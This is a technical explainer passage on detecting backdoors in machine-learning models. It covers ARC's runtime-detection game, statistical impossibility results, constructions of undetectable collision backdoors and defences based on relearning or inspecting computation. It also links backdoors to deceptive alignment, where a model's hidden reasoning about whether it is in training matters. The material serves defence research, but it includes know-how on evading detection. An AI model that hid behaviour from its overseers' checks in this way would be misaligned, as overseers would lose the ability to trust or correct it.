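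This test is almost useless for a single model. But if the bank could collect 2,000 of Snoogle's models, each with its own independently planted matrix, the combined total would be about 3.2 standard deviations too low, which would be strong evidence of planting. A negligible advantage could not build up in this way. So although the 2026 backdoor is statistically undetectable in a single model, it is not computationally undetectable under a strict reading of the earlier definition. Snoogle can reduce the risk by compressing more heavily. To bring √(m/n) down to 0.001, it would need a million inputs for every output of the first layer.

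### What the owner can do with a collision

The owner can make two distant inputs produce nearly the same output. In the example, x and x + z are √10,000 = 100 units apart. This could cause harm in a system that compares embeddings. An altered picture might match one it no longer resembles, or a filter might let a file through because the file appears harmless.

This power is much narrower than the one Snoogle had in the loan example. The owner cannot choose an output and find an input that produces it, or make the model perform a hidden behaviour. The owner also cannot choose what x + z looks like. Because z is random, adding it to a picture looks like adding noise. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, a change of one unit per pixel is hardly visible, and a good model should give both images almost the same embedding. To get a visible difference, the owner has to add a multiple of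 z, which increases the difference in output by the same factor. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether similar methods could give an attacker other or stronger kinds of control.

### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. They trained an embedding network whose frozen first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings identified about 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most about 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the network could still learn something useful under the three constraints. Adding a multiple of z could push pixels outside the permitted range, so the researchers made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. They then used the backdoor to alter a picture of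 an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's was.

The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. Here n/m is about 3, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, and dividing by √(nm) ≈ 448 gives a guaranteed strength below 1. The formula for the total variation distance gives about 0.57, and the sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of roughly 16 percentage points. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the precise distance for realistic sizes to future work.

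Their other experiment tested whether outsiders could find collisions in a single layer. They planted a vector in matrices with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30, and ran three algorithms that look for vectors the matrix sends close to zero. The results below are all on the same scale.

| m | Planted vector | Best result of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
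| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted vector did better by a factor of about 190 million to 390 million. A standard statistical test also found nothing abnormal in the rows of a planted matrix.

A fourth algorithm, LLL, searches for short vectors in lattices. It is certain to find the planted vector if the owner makes Az so close to zero that no other vector comes near matching it. In matrices with n up to 50, LLL failed as long as Az was not too close to zero. For larger matrices, the researchers expect rounding errors to make it fail however close to zero Az is.

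These results don't confirm the statistical theorem, because the planted vectors were millions of times better than the theorem allows for matrices of that size. An honestly generated matrix would almost certainly contain no sign vector that good, so a search through all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors would expose the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible, but have not proved, that no efficient test can detect such a vector. If so, this stronger backdoor would be computationally undetectable.

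## Is it easier to flag a triggered input than to certify a whole model?

Suppose the bank asks a certifier to confirm that its embedding network, which has a strongly compressing first layer, contains no collisions. Almost no honest network of this kind would pass, because honest ones have collisions too. On a scale where a random sign vector scores about 1 and lower is better, the best collisions in the network with 10,000 inputs score about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, according to the bounds given by Bogdanov and colleagues. The best known efficient algorithm only gets down to about 0.1.

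So the bank asks instead whether somebody planted a collision. Planting one hardly changes the distribution of the weights, so the bank needs to find out whether anyone knows the vector z. It would learn more by investigating Snoogle than by inspecting the network. Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier backdoor also defeats every efficient certifier, and they conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor.

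The bank might still catch someone using the backdoor. Once a customer submits an application that triggers the signature backdoor, the bank can change one bit of the signature and run the classifier again, without reading any weights. The classifier then returns the decision it would have made without the backdoor, and an approval that turns into a refusal because of one trivial bit is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to make the backdoor survive small changes, so this check is easy to defeat, but it shows how much a suspect input can help.

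### ARC's game

Christiano and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the theory conference ITCS in 2025, study runtime detection because of these results on certification. They define it as a game about functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. All the functions belong to a class F that the defender knows, such as decision trees up to a certain size. With a referee added to handle the random choices, the game goes as follows:

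1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs: f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
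4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the clean pair wins, and so does rejecting the backdoored pair. The defender also wins on receiving an f* that breaks the rules in step 3.

The defender gets the full description of one function and can draw more random inputs from D, labelled by that function. The defender never sees the other function, since comparing the two would make the game trivial.

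The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. In symbols, the strategy must satisfy

E_{x*}[ min_{f*} Pr(defender wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ for every D and f,

where the average is over triggers drawn from D. Guessing wins half the time, so only a confidence above ½ means anything.

An efficient version of the definition requires the strategy to run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and to work whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some fixed polynomial p. Without such a limit on ε, the attacker could change so many answers that even a defender with unlimited time would lose, except in trivial classes.

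In the bank's case, Snoogle commits to an honest classifier, the referee names an applicant at random, and Snoogle must change the classifier to reverse its decision on that applicant while leaving nearly all other decisions the same. The trigger comes from the same distribution as every other application, so the defender learns nothing from the application alone. Examining only the classifier would be certification, so the useful evidence is in how the classifier treats this particular application.

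Real models output more than a single 0 or 1. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this matters much, because a defender can read a longer output one bit at a time.

### Why the order of the moves matters

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess. The attacker would take two functions that agree on nearly all inputs, call one of them clean, and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. Under the rules, neither function would be more normal than the other. ARC breaks this symmetry by drawing the trigger at random.

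A random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing the clean function. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. In the bank example, each function approves exactly one application. Let 1ₐ be the function that approves only a, and let D be the uniform distribution over all 2ⁿ inputs.

This class has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be. The VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Here, for any one application, some function approves it and another refuses it, but no function approves two applications.

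Now suppose the attacker sees x* first. The attacker chooses a clean function f that approves only x*, and a function f* that approves only some random input b. The clean function is the one that makes an exception for x*, so the attacker is removing a backdoor rather than inserting one. The two functions disagree only on x* and b, so the attacker needs an ε of only 2/2ⁿ, or about two in a million when n is 20. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. In both cases, the defender sees a function that approves one random input, paired with an independent random input. With a small adjustment for the rare case where b equals x*, the two cases have the same distribution, so no defender can win more than half the time.

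Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose a clean function 1ₐ before the referee draws the trigger x*. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so the clean function outputs 0 on it and the backdoored function must output 1. The only function in the class that does this outputs 1 on x* and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore reject any input on which the function outputs 1. On uniform inputs, this strategy loses with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million when n is 20.

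The same class shows that certification can be much harder than runtime detection. If the attacker chooses a at random, the clean function and the backdoored function each approve one random application. A certifier who sees only the function can then do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power, while the runtime defender wins almost every time. Runtime detection is never harder than certification in this game, because a defender with a reliable certifier could ignore the input and reject every backdoored function.

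This comparison makes runtime detection look slightly easier than it is in practice, because the game never pairs a backdoored function with an ordinary input. A bank that kept using a backdoored classifier would see mostly ordinary inputs, and would want its detector not to flag them.

The random trigger stands in for a difference between f and f* that is hard to formalise. In deceptive alignment, ARC expects this difference to lie in the model's internal reasoning, such as its analysis of whether it is in training. Whether a random trigger is a realistic substitute is a separate question. ARC also suggests other rules that could break the symmetry. The game could require the clean function to be learned from a dataset, or let the attacker choose the trigger from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. It could also limit the attacker's computing power, or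 show the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

### The cost of checking every input

A certifier checks the model once, before the bank uses it, while a runtime detector must check every input for as long as the model is in use. The bank must also hold back each answer until the check is finished. A loan decision can wait an hour, but in a system that must act immediately, a slow check may be useless because the harm would happen before the detector raised an alarm.

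The computation needed to check an input varies greatly. ARC's general strategy trains fresh models on the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the input. For efficiently learnable classes, the proof uses just over 200 ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 for 99 per cent confidence. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, ARC found a check that takes about as long as running the tree once.

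False alarms may be a bigger problem. The game gives equal weight to false alarms and missed triggers, so a confidence of 99 per cent allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2 per cent. Suppose both error rates are 1 per cent and one application in a million carries a trigger. Out of a million applications, the bank would get about 10,000 false alarms and probably one real alarm. It would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half its alarms to be real. ARC's definition covers confidence that high, but the attacker may then have to keep to a smaller ε, and the defender may need more time.

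Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that researchers test almost all published defences only on backdoored models, without measuring the false-alarm rate on clean ones.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test for data poisoning. Clean training examples and their labels come from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces a fraction γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. A coin toss decides whether the detector gets a model trained on clean or poisoned data. The detector also gets some extra clean examples, and its probability of error must be at most α for every allowed pair of distributions.

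The assumptions favor the detector. The total variation distance between P₀ and P_b is at least 1 − β for some small β, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Pichler and colleagues also prove their main result for a detector that is given the whole training set and the exact P₀. If that detector fails, one given only the weights and some clean examples fails too.

They find that if there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some pair of distributions. If there are finitely many possible examples, K, achieving an error of α requires at least roughly √(βK ln(1/2α)) training examples. The bound requires no cryptographic assumption and applies even to detectors with unlimited computing power.

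The proof resembles the birthday problem. Let P₀ be uniform over all K possible examples. The attacker secretly makes a random list of about βK of them and draws the poisoned examples from it, which gives the distribution P_b. P_b meets the distance requirement because it covers such a small part of the K examples. But to someone who doesn't have the list, the poisoned examples look like ordinary random draws until one repeats. Repeats only become likely when the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length, just as 23 people are enough for a shared birthday to be more likely than not.

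For β = 0.001 and an error of 10 per cent, the bound requires at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and 10¹⁸¹²⁵² for ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs. It requires 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census records, and only about 10 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

Detection is possible when there are few possible examples. The detector counts how often each one occurs in the training set and compares the frequencies with P₀. If there are 10 possible examples and a tenth of the data is poisoned, the theorem guarantees an error below 10 per cent with about 27,000 training examples. With 100 possible examples, the same guarantee requires about 3.8 million.

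The image figures are less alarming than they sound. The MNIST figure assumes a worst case in which every arrangement of pixels is equally likely, and nearly all of those arrangements are noise. A detector that only has to work on handwritten digits could do far better, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific settings.

The definition also doesn't require the poisoning to change the model's behavior. In the proof's worst case, a poisoned training set without repeats has the same distribution as a clean one when averaged over the attacker's possible lists, so models trained on it behave like clean models on average. The attacker knows the list, but the theorem doesn't show that this knowledge gives any control over the model.

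They also give an example in which the poisoning does alter the classifier. The data are two clusters of points in a plane. The detector projects each labelled point onto a fixed line and tests whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line reverses the labels of some points and shifts the points so that their projections keep this distribution. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the classifier's boundary moved, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of tampering.

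Pichler and colleagues extend the impossibility result to runtime detection. The detector is given either a clean model with a clean input or a backdoored model with a triggered input. Let r be the probability of the less likely case. If there are infinitely many possible examples, the detector's worst-case error is at least r. When the two cases are equally likely, this means the detector does no better than guessing in the worst case. But if one input in a million carries a trigger, r is at most one in a million, and even a detector that never raises an alarm has an error no larger than that.

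Pichler and colleagues' result is compatible with ARC's proof that some classes of functions are defendable. ARC's game requires the backdoor to reverse the model's answer on the trigger, and the original and backdoored functions must both come from a class F that the defender knows. Pichler and colleagues require neither. They conclude that a useful detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that researchers should test it against attackers who know how it works. In ARC's game, the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and the defender relies on the limits of F and on the trigger being random.

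## How is defence related to learning?

In ARC's game, the defender receives a function f′ that may be clean or backdoored, an input x′ and the answer f′(x′). The defender could win by correctly predicting the clean function f's answer on x′ and comparing it with f′(x′). Predicting a function's answer on a new input from its answers on random inputs is an ordinary learning problem. The defender's problem is harder because it has to learn f from examples whose labels may come from a backdoored function.

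Christiano and colleagues prove that the success of a defender with unlimited computing power depends almost entirely on ε, the largest fraction of ordinary inputs whose answers the attacker may change, and on d, the VC dimension of the class F.

Suppose each classifier in F approves the applicants whose income is above its own cut-off. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Now suppose the application form has 99 yes-or-no questions. Each classifier gives every question a weight, adds up the weights of the questions answered "yes" plus a constant, and approves the applicant if the total is positive. This class has a VC dimension of 100. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

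The theorem gives the highest confidence that any defender can guarantee as

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The proof narrows this factor down. Until they reach ½, which is the failure rate of guessing, the best defender's probability of failure is at most 15dε and at least ½(d − 1)ε. The defender can therefore be almost sure of winning if ε is small compared with 1/d, and not otherwise.

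### Relearning the function

The defender can draw random inputs, label them with the suspect function, train a new model on them and check its output on x′. A very large sample would be a mistake because the backdoored function f* also belongs to F, so a good learner with enough examples will recover f* itself, including the backdoor.

Random errors in the labels would matter much less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a standard result that if each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, it would need only about 1.6 times as many. But the attacker's changes aren't random, and f* fits them perfectly.

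The defender therefore uses a sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, in which case all its labels match the clean function's. The sample must still be large enough for accurate predictions. To balance the two requirements, ARC uses a learning method from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given m − 1 labelled examples, this method predicts the label of one more random input with an error probability of at most d/m, whatever the function and the distribution.

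Their method lists every way in which functions in F can label the m inputs, and connects two labellings if they differ on exactly one input. Knowing m − 1 of the labels leaves either one possible labelling or two connected ones. For each connected pair, the method fixes in advance which labelling to guess. Haussler and colleagues showed how to make these choices so that each labelling is rejected in at most d of its pairs. Whatever the true labelling is, the method therefore errs on at most d of the m inputs when it predicts each one's label from the other labels. The input to be predicted is equally likely to be any of the m, so the probability of error is at most d/m.

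Take d = 100, as for the form with 99 questions, and ε = 10⁻⁶. The defence then works as follows:

1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and label them with f′. If f′ is backdoored, the sample contains an altered input with probability at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.2.
2. Use the sample to predict the answer on x′. With labels from the clean function, this prediction would be wrong with probability at most 100/200,001, or about 0.0005.
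3. Repeat both steps with fresh samples, for example 2,000 times.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

If f′ is clean, on average at most 0.0005 of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, more than half of them are therefore wrong at most 0.001 of the time.

If f′ is backdoored, a vote can be wrong because the sample contained an altered input or because the learner would have erred even with clean labels. For half the votes to be wrong, at least one of these causes must affect at least a quarter of all the votes. Altered inputs affect each vote independently with probability at most 0.2, so the chance that they affect a quarter of the 2,000 votes is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The learner's errors affect a quarter of the votes with probability at most 4 × 0.0005 = 0.002. Averaged over the clean and backdoored cases, the probability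 of failure is about 0.0015, which matches 15dε.

More votes would hardly reduce this figure. Voting deals with altered inputs because every sample is drawn afresh, but all the votes concern the same x′, and if x′ is an unusual application, every vote might be wrong. This is why the defence needs the trigger to be random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input on which the learner reliably gets the clean function wrong.

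Christiano and colleagues adapted this proof from a theorem by Hanneke and colleagues about data poisoning. They describe the defence as a kind of regularisation, meaning a method that favours simpler or more typical functions. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the attacker has to choose a function that is atypical for its class, and relearning replaces it with a more typical one that agrees with it almost everywhere.

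The defence needs only labelled examples and the output of f′ on x′. The lower limit of ½(d − 1)ε applies even to defenders who read the function's full description. So if computing power is unlimited, this white-box access can reduce the probability of failure by at most a constant factor. In the example, it could reduce the probability from 0.0015 to 0.00005 at best.

### How the attacker wins when ε is larger

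The lower limit comes from considering the blank form and the 99 forms with exactly one "yes". The classifier's constant determines its decision on the blank form. The weight for each question can then be set to produce either decision on the form that answers "yes" only to that question. The class can therefore produce every possible pattern of decisions on these 100 forms.

Suppose ordinary applications consist of these 100 forms in equal proportions, and ε is 0.01. The attacker picks the clean function's decisions by tossing a coin for each form. When the referee names the trigger, the attacker reverses only the decision on that form. The result is still a pattern of 100 fair coin tosses, and it carries no information about which form is the trigger. Whether the defender receives the clean pair or the backdoored one, it sees a random pattern and a random form, so it can only guess which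 it received.

With a smaller ε, the attacker can't change the decisions on forms this common, but it can choose a distribution in which most forms are rare. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it gives each of the 99 forms with one "yes" a probability of one in a million and makes nearly every application blank. If the trigger is the blank form, the attacker has no permitted move and loses. The trigger is one of the other 99 forms with probability 0.000099. The attacker then reverses one decision as before, and the defender has to guess. The defender loses half of these games, which gives the limit of about 0.00005.

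No bank receives applications like these, and a defender facing a more natural distribution may do better than the theorem guarantees. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the distribution is fixed in advance, and points out that ARC's attacker can choose it, which makes defence harder. However, ARC's attacker has no influence over the trigger, which makes defence easier. Despite these differences, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also finds that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension.

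For large neural networks, the guarantee is weak. If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, 15dε falls below ½ only when ε is below about one in 30 billion, and each vote then needs at least 6 billion examples. The Alignment Research Center notes that VC-dimension bounds are notoriously loose for neural networks. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require, which would also help a defence based on learning.

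ARC also argues that ε is probably small enough in the case of deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model and a robustly aligned one disagreed on much more than a 1/d fraction of ordinary inputs, they would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. The argument assumes that developers train on a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters, and it leaves out constant factors.

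No real defender has unlimited computing power. In his talk on the ARC paper, Hilton said the result may still be useful because faster techniques can sometimes approximate a very slow algorithm. Machine learning developers already rely on this when they train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, instead of searching for the best possible network.

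### Averaging over nearby functions

In relearning, the defender discards the suspect function and learns a new one from its outputs. Christiano and colleagues describe another defence, which keeps the function, and credit Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier version. The defender doesn't trust f′ on every input but knows that it is close to the clean function overall, so it checks the outputs of functions close to f′ on x′.

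Let |h − f′| be the fraction of ordinary inputs on which a function h disagrees with f′. The defender starts with a prior P, which assigns a probability to every function in F, and then draws one function h with probability

Q(h) ∝ P(h) exp(−m|h − f′|).

It accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise. The distribution of h is a Boltzmann distribution, and a larger m keeps h closer to f′. The exponential is also roughly the probability that h and f′ agree on m random inputs, so m has the same role as the sample size in relearning.

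Suppose the defender has received f*. For every h, the distances |h − f| and |h − f*| differ by at most ε. Replacing f with f* therefore changes the exponential and the total that the defender divides by to get probabilities by a factor of at most e^(mε) each. So each h is at most e^(2mε) times as likely to come up as it would be if the defender had received f. With m = 1/ε, this factor is e², or about 7.4.

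The same factor limits how often h gives the wrong answer on the trigger. The attacker gains little by tailoring f* to the trigger, because no f* within distance ε can move the probabilities by more. The defender's probability of failure is then at most

e^(2mε) × (average of |h − f| when h is drawn around f).

ARC's earlier example, in which each function approves a single application, illustrates this. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely applications and f* approves only the trigger x*. Every other function in the class differs from f* on exactly two inputs, so ε can be as small as 2/2²⁰. With m = 1/ε and a uniform prior, each of the other functions gets a weight of e⁻¹, compared with 1 for f*. Because there are about a million of them, the defender draws f* with a probability of only 2.6 in a million. If it draws any other function, that function refuses x*, and the defender correctly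 rejects the input.

For a general class, ARC proves that the probability of failure is of order dε log(1/(dε)). This is worse than relearning by a logarithmic factor, which is about 9 for d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The extra factor appears because the draw is never certain to return one particular function, just as a learner who knows that some labels are wrong remains somewhat unsure of the answer. ARC also shows that any proof based on the inequality above must include this factor.

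The guarantee depends on the prior. If the clean function is drawn at random from some prior, the defender can use the same one. If the attacker picks the clean function, the defender needs to choose a prior more carefully. For example, the defender can draw m random inputs, list every way functions in F can label them, pick one of these labellings at random, and take any function in F that fits it. In a particular game, the defender can also measure how far the functions it draws tend to be from f′. If they are close, the defence is probably accurate for this clean function, regardless of its accuracy in the worst case.

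ARC considers this approach more promising than relearning for real backdoors. It takes a single draw instead of many rounds of training, and a defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the network's weights. ARC also hopes the approach could pick up anomalies that were already in the clean function, because a small change to f hardly changes the distribution of h.

### Defenders with limited time

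The learning method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs a faster one. Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of efficient learning in 1984. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if it can be learned from random examples to any chosen accuracy and confidence. An efficient learning algorithm must run in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability. It must work for every distribution and every function in F, and it must output a model that runs in polynomial time, though this model need not belong to F.

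Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender still votes over small samples but replaces the exponential method with an efficient PAC learner. To keep the defender's probability of failure at or below δ, the learner's error and probability of failure are each set to at most δ/12, so each prediction made from clean labels is wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner's mistakes then add at most δ/2 to the defender's probability of failure. Using about 200 ln(1/δ) votes, as before, keeps the contribution from altered inputs below δ/2 as well.

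For 99 per cent confidence, the learner's two targets are each one in 1,200. If it needs a million examples to reach them, the guarantee covers backdoors that alter at most one in 5 million ordinary inputs, because a sample of a million then has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input. A learner that needs more examples protects only against backdoors that alter a smaller share of inputs.

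The defender also has an advantage over an ordinary learner, because it holds the function and can run it on inputs of its choice. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this advantage with parity functions, which return whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. Cryptographers believe that learning a parity function from random examples is infeasible if some of the labels are wrong, but an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin learns it easily by choosing its own inputs. But in ARC's game, the backdoored function only has to agree with the clean one on inputs that are common under D, so the attacker can falsify the answers on rare inputs that the defender is likely to query.

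### Defence without learning

Christiano and colleagues show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised setting where every program can consult a random oracle. The oracle answers each new question with a coin toss and gives the same answer whenever any program repeats the question.

Each function in the class has a key K of n bits. To evaluate the function on x, a program sends K and x together to the oracle and returns its answer. Two functions with different keys therefore agree only by chance, on about half of all inputs. The defender can win by accepting everything, because an attacker who may change at most a small fraction ε of the answers can't find another function in the class that is close enough. The attacker could choose a distribution concentrated on a few inputs, where two functions might agree by luck, but then altering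 any one of those inputs would change more than a fraction ε of the answers.

Learning such a function takes exponential time. Suppose n is 40 and a learner runs for 1.5⁴⁰ steps, or about 11 million. It can write at most 11 million bits, so it has at most 2^(11 million) possible outputs. Each output has a chance of at most e^(−2³⁷) of matching a random function on three quarters of the inputs, where 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Even with so many possible outputs, the chance that any of them matches this well is almost zero.

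The examples contain enough information to identify the function, so learning fails only when the learner must be efficient. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a few dozen would be enough for a learner with time to try all 2⁴⁰. The class has a VC dimension of at most 40, and the theorem about unlimited computing power applies to it.

A class in which the attacker has no valid backdoor to insert is not a very satisfying example of defence. ARC therefore extends the class by giving each function one exception, so that a function now consists of a key, a special input and the answer on that input. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker can always insert a backdoor by making the trigger the special input and reversing its answer. This changes at most two of the 2ⁿ answers, because it may also remove the clean function's own exception.

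The defender reads the function's description and rejects if x′ is the special input. This takes one comparison and gives a false alarm on a random input with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The class is still infeasible to learn, so relearning would not help, and a defender who could only query the function could not tell whether the answer on x′ was the oracle's or the attacker's. An efficient defender needs white-box access to win here, although such access added at most a constant factor when computing power was unlimited.

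ARC concedes that this example is contrived. The location of the exception is even written openly in the functions. Small decision trees are a more natural case, and ARC has a check for them that is faster than any learning algorithm. However, nobody seems to know whether small decision trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples.

The random oracle is another weakness, since no real program has access to one. A table of random answers fixed in advance would need exponentially many entries, so no efficient program could use it in place of the oracle. ARC conjectures that if one-way functions exist, some class of functions that programs can evaluate efficiently is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The obvious candidate replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function, which uses a short key to compute answers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish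 from coin tosses.

The existing proof doesn't carry over directly, because two different keys of a pseudorandom function might produce nearly the same answers. For example, a designer could add a bit to the key that affects the answer on only one input. The function would still look random to anyone without the key, but the attacker could flip that bit to get a legal backdoor. ARC thinks adapting the proof may not be too hard.

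Finding a natural class with the same property looks harder. Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) with polynomially many gates and logarithmic depth. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and logarithmic depth means that doubling the number of inputs adds only a constant number of layers. These circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering a number from the remainder of its cube after division by a product of two unknown primes.

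ARC asks whether this class is efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about which problems are hard. If it is, the defence cannot work by relearning the circuit from random examples, because no efficient algorithm can do that for every circuit in the class. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists finding a natural class that is defendable but not learnable as a central challenge. As of October 2026, no published work appears to resolve either ARC's conjecture or its question about shallow circuits.

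## Can a defender judge an input by how the model computed its answer?

Relearning uses labelled examples from the suspect model but not the computation that produced the labels. A defender with white-box access could instead follow the model's computation on the suspect input. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the model's structure in this way. Their main example concerns decision trees.

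### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about an input. Each answer determines the next question, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose the bank's form has 100 such questions, every pattern of answers is equally likely, and each classifier is a tree with at most 1,000 leaves. Let the depth of a leaf be the number of different questions on the path to it. A random application reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, because each of the k answers has an even chance of matching the path.

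Let ε be 2⁻⁶⁰, and suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the clean tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. The two paths together contain at most k + k* different questions. Any application with the same answers to those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees give it different outputs, as they do for the trigger. Such applications make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total, and the attacker may change the output for at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all applications. Therefore k + k* must be at least 60, so at least one of the two depths is 30 or more.

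The deep leaf is very unlikely to be in the clean tree. That tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and each leaf at depth 30 or more receives at most 2⁻³⁰ of all applications. A random application therefore reaches one of these leaves with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 in 10 million. The same limit applies to the trigger, because the referee draws it at random after the attacker has chosen the clean tree. So the defender can reject any application whose path includes 30 or more different questions and lose less than one game in a million.

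For a tree with s leaves and a permitted failure probability of δ, the defender rejects an input if 2^−depth is at most δ/s. This works whenever ε is below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and 99 per cent confidence, the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions, and this works if the attacker changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion.

The proof requires the answers on the form to be independent. Suppose one question asks whether the applicant owns a car, another asks whether she pays for car insurance, and the answers nearly always match. A tree that uses only the first answer and one that uses only the second will disagree on very few applications, even though every leaf has depth 1. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant over large regions of inputs, perhaps even when inputs are not uniformly distributed.

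This check flags an answer if the tree reached it by a path that ordinary applications hardly ever take, whereas a defence based on learning flags an answer that looks wrong. The defender runs the tree once, on the suspect application, without drawing examples or predicting the clean tree's answer. A defender who could only query the tree could not use the check, because two trees can give the same answer to every application and still have leaves at different depths.

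For decision trees, examining the computation is faster than relearning the tree but has no other practical advantage. Algorithms that can choose which inputs to query can learn small trees in polynomial time under uniform inputs. A defender who has the tree can answer those queries by evaluating it, so relearning would also take polynomial time.

### A backdoor with no rare parts

The same idea might work for Boolean formulas, which combine inputs using AND and OR gates. The defender would record the values each gate receives while the formula processes the suspect input, and reject the input if any gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce.

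Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. In the version with four inputs, the clean formula is x₄x₃, which means "x₄ AND x₃", and the backdoored formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means OR. Multiplying out the brackets reduces this to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. It differs from the clean formula only when the first three inputs are 1 and the fourth is 0, so the only possible trigger is (1,1,1,0). The table follows the trigger through the backdoored formula and counts how many of the 16 possible inputs give each gate the same pair of values.

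| Gate | Values it receives on the trigger | Inputs that produce the same values |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| x₁ OR the result | 1, 0 | 6 of 16 |
| That result AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 of 16 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| Third result OR fourth result | 1, 0 | 4 of 16 |
| That result AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 of 16 |

Every gate receives a common pair of values. The trigger is not rare here either, at one input in 16, but Read's construction extends to any number of input bits. With 40 bits, the trigger is one input in about a trillion, and each possible pair of values still occurs at every gate on at least an eighth of random inputs.

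The check fails because each intermediate result can be 1 for two reasons. In the four-input formula, (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₄ and x₂ are both 1. The next gate receives a 1 in either case. In the longer formula, the first reason requires a growing run of inputs to be 1, so by the end of the chain almost every 1 comes from the second reason. The trigger is the only input that makes the whole formula output 1 for the first reason alone.

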